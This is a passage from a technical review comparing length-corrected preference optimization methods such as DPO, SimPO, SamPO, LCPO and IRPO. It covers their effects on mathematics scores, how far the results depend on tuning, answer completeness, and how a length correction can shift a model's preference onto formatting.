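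That drawback suggests a more general explanation, that a supervised term preserves mathematics partly by limiting how much the model changes. ORPO and KTO also had lower length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four settings. The falling-likelihood explanation has exceptions too. RRHF has a supervised term but scored 4.78 in Mistral-Base, the worst result in the table, while KTO has none and beat the SFT model there by 10 points. KTO often did better than DPO in mathematics, perhaps because its loss rewards making a chosen answer more likely than under the reference model, whatever happens to rejected answers.

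Chat-centred training data can't be the whole explanation, because all these methods used the same data within each setting. In Mistral-Base, training on the same pairs lowered DPO's score by 6 points and raised ORPO's by 14. UltraFeedback's chosen answers came from a range of other models, so a supervised term could teach the Base models something new. In the Instruct settings, the chosen answers were the model's own samples, and no method beat the SFT model.

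The choice of pairs still matters. When the stronger reward model relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data, DPO's GSM8K score rose from 49.81 to 54.51, R-DPO's from 43.90 to 52.99 and SimPO's from 50.72 to 55.65. R-DPO's additional loss relative to DPO shrank from 5.9 points to 1.5. SimPO now scored about a point above DPO, with chat answers 11% shorter. (Its $\beta$ and $\gamma$ had also changed, to 10 and 3.)

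Part of the measured loss may come from the test itself. Chat models are trained on conversations with markers around each turn, and Meng and colleagues suspect that their GSM8K prompts didn't match the format of the training data. Lu and colleagues tested a SimPO model that Meng's group had released, using eight worked examples and their own evaluation setup. It scored 72.93, against 75.06 for the original Llama 3 model. This is very likely the same model that lost 18 points in the table above, because its AlpacaEval scores almost match those of the first Llama-3-Instruct SimPO model. Weaker mathematical ability alone can't easily explain a loss of 18 points on one version of the test and 2 on another.

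A format mismatch doesn't explain everything, though. After users complained about the released Llama 3 models, Meng and colleagues tested SimPO models trained at three learning rates, which set the size of each training update. They ran GSM8K without worked examples in a uniform evaluation setup.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K, no worked examples | MMLU, no worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
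| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 1e-6 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

At the highest rate, the model lost 21 points in mathematics and 7 in general knowledge. At half that rate, it lost 1.5 points in mathematics and still gained 18.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues call these losses catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data.

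Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model. When they trained SimPO on Tulu2-13B at a learning rate of 1e-6, its GSM8K score fell from 40.6 to 29.6. On Llama3-8B-Instruct at 4e-7, the score stayed at 75.1. DPO's score did not fall at either rate. SimPO therefore seems more sensitive to the learning rate than DPO, which would make sense because SimPO's loss has no reference model.

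This weakens SimPO's best chat result for Llama 3, because the model that scored 53.7 was also the one that got worse at mathematics. The model trained at a learning rate of 5e-7 kept its mathematical ability but scored 44.6 on chat, below plain DPO's 48.2. But the DPO model had itself lost 14 points on the five-example version of GSM8K, so a fair comparison would have to lower DPO's learning rate too.

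Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with DPO and SimPO on the model's own answers, and its mathematics scores did not fall. The original model scored 87.4 on GSM8K, the DPO version 88.5, and the SimPO versions between 87.4 and 88.3 at three learning rates. SimPO's best length-controlled win rate was 72.4, against 67.8 for DPO. Length normalization therefore doesn't inherently damage mathematics, and on this model it improved the chat score without measurably lowering scores elsewhere. Meng and colleagues don't know why the two model families differ.

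### SamPO and LD-DPO on tests with fixed answers

Lu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback itself and found no general loss in mathematics performance, with or without a length correction. The table shows GSM8K scores, average scores on their five fixed-answer tests, and average answer length on AlpacaEval 2. Their "length-normed DPO" is evidently R-DPO, since they credit it to Park and colleagues and set a penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$.

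| Training | Tulu2-13B: GSM8K | Five tests | Tokens | Llama3-8B-Instruct: GSM8K | Five tests | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.56 | 49.69 | 262 | 75.06 | 61.09 | 421 |
| DPO | 43.44 | 52.80 | 372 | 75.59 | 62.76 | 422 |
| R-DPO | 40.71 | 52.57 | 250 | 76.12 | 61.82 | 377 |
| SimPO | 29.57 | 50.52 | 336 | 75.06 | 64.06 | 375 |
| SamPO | 41.55 | 52.99 | 339 | 76.56 | 64.18 | 375 |
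| DPO, reference model updated during training | 42.08 | 52.92 | 400 | 74.91 | 62.60 | 403 |
| SamPO, reference model updated during training | 42.08 | 53.36 | 347 | 77.81 | 65.55 | 377 |

Most of the differences on GSM8K are small enough that they could be due to chance on 1,300 questions. SamPO scores 1.9 points below DPO on one model and 1.0 above it on the other. SamPO's largest gain is a 2.9-point lead on Llama3-8B-Instruct when both methods update the reference model. Two more runs of that SamPO version with different random seeds scored 77.56 and 78.01, so its result is stable, but Lu and colleagues report only one run for DPO. On Tulu2-13B the two versions tied.

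SamPO's lead over DPO in the five-test average for Llama3-8B-Instruct comes mostly from IFEval, where it scored 57.0 against 51.8. IFEval includes word limits, so a model that controls its length better could score higher on it without reasoning better. Answer length and mathematics scores seem fairly independent at this scale. On the same model, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 lengthened SamPO's average chat answer from 317 to 424 tokens, while its GSM8K score went from 76.4 to 77.0.

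The human evaluation of the 72-billion-parameter model gives the strongest result for reasoning. Annotators accepted 69.5% of the SFT model's answers to difficult mathematics and logic questions, 73.3% of DPO's and 83.6% of SamPO's. SamPO's 10-point lead over DPO is larger than its lead in reading comprehension (2.2 points) or role-play (6.2). With at least 500 questions, it is also several times the standard error. Each method was trained only once, but the annotators were judging whether answers were acceptable, so they had little reason to favor short ones.

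Liu and colleagues also claim that LD-DPO significantly improves reasoning, and they argue that overlong answers had been hurting it. This agrees with SamPO's result, but they tuned their own method more than its rivals. Length normalization also did better on the fixed-answer benchmarks in *Tulu 3*, but the tuning was uneven there too. These results show that a model can keep its mathematical ability after a length correction, and they give some evidence that the correction improves reasoning at larger scale.

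### Cutting the working on purpose

Length has become a bigger issue since 2025 because of reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before they answer and can use thousands of tokens on a problem that a chat model would answer in a few hundred. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses preference training to shorten these chains. Its method, length controlled preference optimization (LCPO), is designed to teach a preference for short answers, whereas R-DPO and SamPO are designed to stop length from influencing the choice.

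Hong and colleagues started with two models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1. Each model answered every question in a mathematics dataset 16 times, about 22,000 answers in all. For each question that a model got right all 16 times, they used the shortest answer as the chosen one and the longest as the rejected one. Since both answers are correct, the main difference between them is length. Training used only about 800 pairs and 50 steps.

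The loss compares the odds of the two answers' typical tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}, \qquad p(y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the loss normalizes for length as SimPO does, but it needs neither $\beta$ nor a margin. If $\ell$ is an answer's average negative log-probability per token, then $r(y) = -\log(e^{\ell} - 1)$. This is close to $-\log \ell$ when $\ell$ is small, so the logit depends on the ratio of the two answers' $\ell$ and hardly changes if both double. The formula is also ORPO's comparison term without the supervised term, which Hong and colleagues argue hinders learning a preference for length.

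The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens per answer, before and after LCPO.

| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.3 → 85.8 | 2,457 → 946 | 91.8 → 93.0 | 1,677 → 796 |
| MATH-500 | 83.0 → 83.2 | 5,665 → 2,397 | 92.2 → 91.4 | 4,223 → 2,033 |
| Minerva-Math | 26.8 → 27.2 | 7,211 → 2,596 | 36.8 → 39.0 | 5,926 → 2,079 |
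| AMC23 | 70.6 → 70.5 | 10,162 → 4,026 | 88.0 → 86.9 | 6,966 → 3,108 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.7 → 44.8 | 11,715 → 4,921 | 56.8 → 56.1 | 8,789 → 4,222 |
| AIME24 | 29.2 → 29.6 | 16,355 → 8,810 | 51.5 → 48.8 | 13,411 → 6,892 |

LCPO cut the text by 46 to 65%. Average accuracy over the six tests changed by +0.1 points for the smaller model and −0.3 for the larger. The worst drop was 2.7 points, for the 7B model on AIME24. That is 13 of 480 answers, since the test has only 30 competition problems and the model answered each one 16 times. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, accuracy held up about as well, and tokens fell by more than half.

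About half of these models' reasoning text added nothing measurable to accuracy. Deeper cuts by other methods lowered it. L1, which uses reinforcement learning with a limit on tokens, cut the 7B model's output on AIME24 by roughly 74%, to about 3,500 tokens, and accuracy fell from 51.5% to between 21% and 25%. A prompting method that shortened GSM8K answers by 75% lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The methods also differ in other ways, but the results suggest that hard problems need much more of the text than easy ones.

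Hong and colleagues also trained the 7B model on their pairs with the older objectives. DPO scored 92.0% on MATH-500 with 33% fewer tokens and 92.8% on GSM8K with 37% fewer. On the same two tests, SimPO scored 91.8% and 92.9%, and ORPO 91.2% and 91.4%. These scores are all within about a point of the original model's, whereas the 2024 chat experiments showed large losses. DPO shortened answers here without a length correction because the labels favoured short ones. Supervised training on the short answers alone scored 89.4% on GSM8K, 2.4 points below the original, so a supervised term does not always protect mathematical accuracy.

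LCPO does not seem to teach the model any mathematics. Hong and colleagues repeated the training using only questions that the model had answered incorrectly in all 16 attempts, so every chosen answer was wrong. Accuracy stayed about the same as before training, at 92.0% on MATH-500 and 92.5% on GSM8K, while answers became 26% and 19% shorter, respectively. The model apparently learned to write less without losing what it knew. This is evidence against the idea that shorter answers must be worse, but it does not show that removing a length bias improves answers.

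The result also doesn't transfer easily to chat. After LCPO, the 7B model still used 796 tokens on a school word problem, about twice as many as a SamPO model used for a chat answer. Much of a reasoning model's text is checking and repeated attempts, and a 350-token chat answer probably has less that can safely be cut.

### Completeness

An answer can be correct and still leave out something the reader needs, and GSM8K accuracy doesn't measure this. A direct test would list the facts or steps that a good answer requires and count how many each model includes. The main experiments on R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO use win rates, judges' grades and fixed-answer accuracy instead. Few studies have directly compared the completeness of answers from corrected and uncorrected DPO models, so the evidence is indirect.

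When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on the dialogue data, its answers averaged 14.8 tokens, against 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer in the dataset was an offer to provide links, SimPO's answer was "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 78.9% of the time, slightly more often than it preferred DPO's. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO averaged 32 tokens and won only 33% of comparisons. One of its summaries, of a post asking for relationship advice, mentioned an age gap but left out both people's ages. These examples show that a model can have a high win rate even when its answers leave out content. They are weaker evidence of how often overcorrection happens, because the models were small and Lu and colleagues did not tune SimPO for them.

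Ferrara and colleagues found that, with an 8B model, a judge's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO, whose answers were longer than DPO's in that experiment. Their own method, BA-DPO, scored 6.1 against DPO's 6.5, and they say they cannot separate this gap from the tokens that BA-DPO removed. The judge may have noticed missing information or simply preferred longer text, so its scores can't replace a count of facts.

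Many factuality scores, by contrast, tend to favor shorter answers. They measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, and precision tends to fall as answers get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers three possible reasons for this. An early error may lead to later ones, a long context may be harder to keep consistent, or the model may state its most reliable facts first and then run out of them. If the last reason is right, a model that stops early will score higher even if its knowledge has not improved.

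Suppose a good answer to a question should include ten facts. A long answer makes twelve claims, eight of which are among those facts, and a short answer makes six, five of which are. The short answer has higher precision, 83% against 67%, but includes only 50% of the required facts, against 80% for the long one. A length-corrected model could therefore improve its precision score by leaving facts out, and only a measure of recall, the share of required facts included, would reveal the omissions.

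*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measures something close to recall, though for prompting and not for DPO training. It compares assistants' answers with and without a stored note that the user prefers short answers, and counts how many critical and optional items the answers keep. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Median words, without → with the note | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
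|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162 → 108 | 97% → 94% | 47% → 40% |

All four models dropped optional items at a higher rate than critical ones, so their cuts were somewhat selective. But all four also dropped critical items, and Gemini, which shortened its answers the most, dropped the most of these. Length explains only part of the loss. Among answers of the same length, Gemini's were 10 percentage points more likely to miss critical items when written with the note, and DeepSeek's were 6 points more likely. The differences for GLM and GPT-6 Luna could be chance.

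GPT-6 Luna's answers became a third shorter, the closest match to what the length corrections did to chat answers, and lost 3 points of critical content. But a model with a note in its prompt can still write the longer answer and select what to leave out, and a model trained with a length penalty may not be as selective.

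## How far the results depend on tuning

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, changing only the learning rate moved SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 38.8% to 53.7%. SimPO's best lead over DPO on that model was 5.5 points. A poor learning rate for either method could therefore reverse their ranking, and developers also have to choose several other settings.

### What the settings do to length and score

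In DPO, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. Park and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$ is associated with longer answers, but those answers may also be better. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ could raise the length-controlled win rate in the Mistral-Base setting, even though the model moved further from its reference. They suspect that staying close to a weak reference model has little value. With the stronger Llama-3-Instruct model, a $\beta$ as large as 10 worked better.

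The learning rate also affects how much training changes a model, and its effect differs between models. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO's length-controlled win rate stayed between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates from 6e-7 to 1e-6.

If $g$ is the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability per token, SimPO's logit is $\beta g - \gamma$. A pair's gradient weight falls to one half when the logit reaches zero, at $g = \gamma/\beta$, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ act together. The table shows the values that Meng and colleagues chose. The last row is a later run on pairs that a stronger reward model had relabelled.

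| Setting | β | γ | Learning rate | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3e-7 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5e-7 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6e-7 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1e-6 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled pairs | 10 | 3 | 1e-6 | 0.30 |

In Mistral-Base, the weight drops to one half when the chosen answer's tokens are about 2.2 times as likely as the rejected answer's, on a geometric average. In Mistral-Instruct, 1.13 times is enough. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, but the values they chose for the two Mistral settings fall outside that range and are the largest and smallest they searched. Better values may lie outside the range they searched, so SimPO may have had room to improve.

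In Mistral-Base, increasing $\gamma$ alone raised the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer the higher reward. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

The formula suggests why accuracy on held-out pairs and the judged quality of answers can favour different values of $\gamma$. For a pair with $\beta = 2$ and a lead of 0.5, the gradient weight is 0.38 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.65 at $\gamma = 1.6$. With a large margin, the model therefore keeps training on pairs it already ranks correctly, which can make the chosen answers less likely as well as the rejected ones. Accuracy on held-out pairs is easy to measure but would favour the largest $\gamma$, so a developer has to generate answers and have someone judge them to find a good value.

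### The advantage of a larger search

Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method and a grid of each method's own settings. The table shows the number of configurations for each starting model, assuming they ran every combination.

| Method | Values tried | Configurations | Expected gain from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 of β | 12 | 1.63 |
| IPO, ORPO, RRHF | 4 of one constant | 16 | 1.77 |
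| R-DPO | 3 of β, 4 of α | 48 | 2.23 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 48 | 2.23 |

The last column assumes that all of a method's configurations are equally good and that their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of 12 scores would then be 1.63 points above the true value, and the highest of 48 would be 2.23 points above it. SimPO and R-DPO would therefore beat DPO by an average of 0.6 points through luck alone.

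If the noise is 1.0 to 1.7 points, as in the repeated runs of Kim and colleagues, the advantage would be between 0.6 and 1.0 points. The true figure is probably lower, because neighbouring configurations produce similar models and all the models answer the same 805 questions.

R-DPO's average lead of 0.75 points over DPO is about what chance would produce, but SimPO's lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points is far too large to be due to chance.

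Liu and colleagues tried ten values of LD-DPO's exponent, from 0.1 to 1.0, but ran each competing method at only one setting. An exponent of 1.0 is plain DPO, so the best of the ten can't score below the DPO model in the same sweep. If the settings didn't really differ and noise had a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs would beat a single run by about 1.5 points on average. LD-DPO's gains ranged from 1.9 to 5.3 points, so noise could explain most of the smallest gain but not most of the largest.

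A larger search also finds real improvements, not just lucky results. These can be large, since SimPO's results vary by 15 points across learning rates. A developer who can do 48 runs benefits from them, but one who can do only three may do better with a method that is less sensitive to tuning.

Luck inflates a published score only if the authors chose their settings on the benchmark they report. Meng and colleagues say they tuned every method thoroughly and "report the best performance", and they don't name a separate set of questions for choosing settings. They tried five sampling temperatures for AlpacaEval 2 with a DPO model and used the one they chose for all methods in that setting, which if anything favours DPO. For Gemma 2, they say they relied solely on automated metrics during development. They probably chose their settings on AlpacaEval 2, though they don't say so directly.

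Choosing settings by length-controlled win rate adds a further bias. The metric seems to overcorrect in favour of short answers, so tuning for it will tend to select settings that produce shorter answers. R-DPO and LD-DPO benefit most because their extra setting directly controls how much length counts.

If SimPO was tuned on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard is a more independent test. SimPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard in all four settings, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. On Gemma 2, the DPO model scored 58.9% on Arena-Hard and the three SimPO models scored 58.3%, 59.1% and 58.3%, although all three had beaten DPO by at least three points on the length-controlled win rate.

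### Whether R-DPO had a fair chance

The smallest $\alpha$ in the R-DPO grid is 0.05, five times the largest value that Park and colleagues used in their main comparison on dialogues. If two answers differ only in length, by 100 tokens, a penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$ cancels a 73% preference among raters for the longer one, and $\alpha = 0.05$ cancels a 99.3% preference.

Still, Park and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05 on UltraFeedback, the dataset in the Base settings. In a small experiment in their appendix, they trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with $\beta = 0.1$. It scored 6.50 on MT-Bench with the penalty and 6.48 without it, and the penalty shortened answers by only 2.5%. On the dialogues, they used a penalty weight of 0.1 in the penalized one of their two long training runs. Meng and colleagues therefore had reason to start their grid at 0.05.

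The upper half of the grid, which contains penalties of 0.5 and 1.0, is harder to justify. At 1.0, a difference of 100 tokens adds 100 to the logit. In their text, Park and colleagues give penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 for the summaries, but their appendix plots show 0.02 and 0.05. If the plots are right, no R-DPO model in their paper used a penalty above 0.1, and half of the 48 configurations were probably of little use.

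On UltraFeedback, Lu and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01, which is lower than any value in Meng and colleagues' grid for R-DPO. It cut Tulu2-13B's answers from 372 tokens to 250, so small penalties can have a strong effect on this data. Meng and colleagues list the values they chose for SimPO but not for R-DPO, so it isn't clear whether R-DPO did best at the edge of their grid. A search over 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 would take the same compute and cover the range they missed.

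### Replacing SimPO's margin

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, object that SimPO adds a setting, $\gamma$, whose best value changes with the model and the data, so each new project requires another search. On 16 GPUs, each SimPO run took them 1.5 hours, so trying 18 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ took 27 hours, compared with 6 hours for DPO's three values of $\beta$. Including the learning rate in the search would multiply both totals by four. They describe SimPO's results as highly sensitive to $\gamma$, which they varied from 0.3 to 1.4 on Llama 3 8B with $\beta$ fixed at 2.5.

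Their method, implicit policy regularized preference optimization (IRPO), computes a margin for each pair. They suppose that one unknown model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. DPO keeps the trained model near the reference model. IRPO instead keeps it near the writer of the chosen answers, and lowers the reward of text that the writer of the rejected answers would be likely to produce. The loss needs only the ratio of the two writers' probabilities, which a classifier can estimate by learning to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. If $d(y)$ is the classifier's probability that $y$ is a chosen answer, the margin is

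$$\gamma'(x, y_w, y_l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{d(y_w)}{1-d(y_w)} - \log\frac{d(y_l)}{1-d(y_l)}\right]$$

The rest of the loss is SimPO's without length normalization. A second version of IRPO divides every term, including the margin, by the answer's length, which makes the margin very small. If the classifier gives the chosen answer 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1, both answers have 300 tokens and $\beta = 2.5$, the margin is about 0.04. The margins chosen for SimPO were between 0.3 and 3. The normalized version is therefore probably close to SimPO with no margin.

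Jang and colleagues trained both versions and retuned the older methods in four of the settings from the SimPO paper. Each cell below shows the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average answer length in characters in brackets.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 / 13.6 (1,712) | 21.8 / 21.6 (1,942) | 12.9 / 13.7 (3,297) | 17.8 / 15.6 (1,635) |
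| Mistral-Instruct | 25.4 / 22.7 (1,721) | 32.8 / 33.8 (2,074) | 28.1 / 38.1 (3,476) | 28.0 / 29.4 (2,332) |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 39.0 / 37.4 (1,921) | 43.5 / 38.6 (1,800) | 40.0 / 45.3 (2,240) | 41.3 / 35.2 (1,721) |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled pairs | 46.6 / 46.0 (2,000) | 50.7 / 45.7 (1,795) | 48.3 / 51.2 (2,187) | 52.3 / 44.0 (1,720) |

Which method wins depends on the metric. Unnormalized IRPO beats SimPO on raw win rate in three of the four settings but loses to it on length-controlled win rate in all four. Jang and colleagues say in their abstract that IRPO beats methods with equally few settings to tune by up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. That figure is the gap in raw win rate between IRPO and DPO on Mistral-Instruct, where IRPO's answers were twice as long as DPO's. The gap in length-controlled win rate is 2.7 points.

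The normalized version beats DPO on the length-controlled rate in every setting, by 2.3 to 5.7 points, and has only one hyperparameter besides the learning rate. It is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't run a large search, but it beats SimPO only on the relabelled pairs. The developer also has to choose between the two versions and select a classifier. Jang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter classifier alongside the Llama models, but for Mistral they trained a 7-billion-parameter one beforehand.

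Removing every hyperparameter except the learning rate seems to reduce performance more. SimPER, a method from 2025, does this by comparing the average token probabilities of the two answers. In the same experiments, its length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 4.8 points below DPO's in all four settings.

### Whether the ranking holds

The 2026 experiments also partly replicate the SimPO paper, because Jang and colleagues used its code, training data and search grids, adding only one more value of $\beta$ to SimPO's grid. The table shows each method's lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate.

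| Setting | R-DPO, 2024 | R-DPO, 2026 | SimPO, 2024 | SimPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +2.3 | +2.7 | +6.4 | +6.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +0.5 | −0.2 | +5.3 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | +0.8 | −0.2 | +4.4 | +4.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled pairs | −0.2 | −0.4 | +5.5 | +4.1 |

SimPO leads in every setting, so its lead isn't an accident of one training run. The two groups' scores for the same method and setting differ by 1.3 points on average across DPO, R-DPO and SimPO. Their scores differ even for the untrained Llama model, at 26.0% and 22.9%. R-DPO's lead is larger than the 1.3-point average difference only in Mistral-Base.

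The data may explain why a length penalty helps in Mistral-Base. Meng and colleagues report that the preference pairs there strongly favour long answers, whereas chosen and rejected answers in Mistral-Instruct have similar lengths. When they added length normalization to DPO and kept the reference model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% in Mistral-Base, almost level with SimPO, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% in Mistral-Instruct. This fits the idea that a correction helps mainly when the labels favour length. But they give no search grid for the normalized version, which needs a larger $\beta$ than plain DPO, so poor tuning could explain the loss in Mistral-Instruct.

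On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead in the 2026 runs was 6.7 points with Mistral-Base and between 1.0 and 1.7 points elsewhere. The smaller leads are within the benchmark's margin of error of about two points.

SimPO's advantage is less reliable outside this recipe. It trailed DPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* even after a search over its hyperparameters. It also won only half of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, who used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ throughout. Among the four settings in the SimPO paper, those values were best only for Llama-3-Base.

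Neither the SimPO paper nor Jang and colleagues report repeated training runs with different random seeds. The standard deviations they publish, mostly between 0.8 and 1.5 points, seem to reflect the limited number of test questions. They don't show how much scores would vary between training runs with the same settings.

### What a fair comparison would need

Each method should get the same number of training runs. With 12 runs each, DPO, R-DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO would take about 90 hours on the hardware that Jang and colleagues used. Sampling settings at random from wide ranges would suit this budget better than a grid search, since SimPO has three settings to tune, including the learning rate, and DPO has two. The ranges should extend well past the values that earlier papers found best. The report should also show how the best score grows with the number of runs, because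 SimPO might trail DPO after three runs and lead after twelve.

Experimenters should choose settings on questions they don't use for the final scores, preferably with a different judge. Splitting AlpacaEval 2 in half would be simple but would raise the standard error of the final scores by about 40%. The selection set should also include mathematics, because choosing by chat score alone can favour a model that has lost other abilities. The Llama 3 models that Jang and colleagues trained fell from 78.1% on GSM8K to 51.2% with DPO, 56.6% with SimPO and 54.6% with IRPO.

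Each winning configuration then needs several training runs with different seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 0.63 points with five runs per method, which is enough to detect a lead of about 1.3 points. The four extra runs per method would bring the total to about 120 hours, compared with 108 hours for the full SimPO search of Jang and colleagues with all four learning rates.

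The results should include every model in the sweep, with raw win rate plotted against average answer length. DPO models with different values of $\beta$ would trace a curve, because $\beta$ affects answer length. A correction that only shortens answers would move a model along that curve, while one that improves them would put it above the curve. Park and colleagues made this kind of plot for nine models per dataset.

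Such a plot needs more than one model per method. On the relabelled Llama pairs, Jang and colleagues' best SimPO model won 45.7% of raw comparisons with answers of 1,795 characters, and their best DPO model won 46.0% with answers of 2,000 characters. A DPO model with a larger $\beta$ might also have written answers of about 1,800 characters. If that model won 46%, SimPO only shortened the answers, but if it won 42%, SimPO made them better for their length.

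## Whether the length preference survives, reverses or returns as formatting

A DPO variant can beat plain DPO at equal answer length because its answers use more bullet points or sound more confident, rather than because their content is better. Judges favour these features as well as length, so a test that adjusts only for length counts them as quality. After a length correction, a model may still prefer long answers, may now prefer short ones, or may rely more on another surface feature that tends to accompany length.

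A preference for length could plausibly return as a preference for formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human raters, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models are all strongly biased towards particular formats, including lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias. Iterative DPO easily exploited such biases, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving the answer.

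### How a length correction can strengthen another preference

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out when DPO teaches a model to rely on a feature that doesn't make answers better. They treat an answer as a list of features and the model's score as a weighted sum of them. As long as the differences in score are small, the weights that minimise the DPO loss satisfy

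$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weight changes from the reference model, and $\mu$ is the average difference in each feature between the chosen and the rejected answer. Each entry of $\Sigma$ is the average product of the differences in two features.

A feature that doesn't matter can gain weight in two ways. In mean bias, the chosen answers have more of the feature on average. In correlation leakage, the feature occurs alongside something raters do reward and gains part of that thing's weight. Both come from the data, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

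The formula also shows what can happen when a correction removes one of two related features. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and ignore formatting, but the longer answer is also the more formatted one in 75% of pairs. The more formatted answer then wins 55% of the time. If we code each difference as +1 or −1, the average differences are 0.2 for length and 0.1 for formatting, and the average product is 0.5:

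$$\theta_{\text{length}} + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{format}} = \frac{0.4}{\beta}, \qquad 0.5\,\theta_{\text{length}} + \theta_{\text{format}} = \frac{0.2}{\beta}$$

The solution is $0.4/\beta$ for length and zero for formatting. The two channels cancel because length fully explains why formatted answers win and the model can use length directly. In real data, raters respond to something like helpfulness, which a model can represent only imperfectly, so the channels will seldom cancel exactly.

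If a correction makes length useless to the model, as length normalization roughly aims to do, the first equation drops out and $\theta_{\text{length}}$ is zero. The second equation then gives formatting a weight of $0.2/\beta$. The model favors formatted answers, although the raters don't care about formatting and plain DPO would have given it no weight.

R-DPO keeps length in the model and adds a fixed term for length to the logit. In this calculation, that penalty lowers the weight on length and leaves the weight on formatting at zero. If the penalty is larger than the raters' preference for length, the weight on length becomes negative. The calculation therefore suggests that normalization may shift the length preference to formatting, while a penalty may reverse it. It assumes a linear score and a model trained to the optimum, so it can only suggest what to look for.

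### Bias substitution in reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) names the general problem. Bias substitution occurs when correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto correlated features. The paper classifies a correction by comparing models trained with and without it, measuring both true quality and surface features other than the one corrected.

| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
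|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a separate class of corrections, the outcome depends on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias, for example answers labelled by people or by a language model.

Developers usually check a correction by testing whether the corrected reward still tracks length on a fixed set of answers. The paper proves that no score computed on such a set can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because training moves a model away from its own reference model, and the fixed answers contain no information about the reference model.

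The proof constructs four reference models in a setting with normally distributed features and a linear reward. A simplified version shows the idea. The optimal model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so if a correction removes a reward of $g$ per unit of length, the average of any other feature changes by

$$-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length}, \text{feature})$$

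where the covariance is the one in the reference model's answers. If the reference model's long answers tend to be more complete, removing the reward for length makes answers less complete. If its long answers ramble and contain more errors, the same correction makes answers more accurate. If they also hedge more, the corrected model sounds more confident. Changing only the reference model can therefore produce each of the four outcomes, while the reward, the correction and the test answers stay the same.

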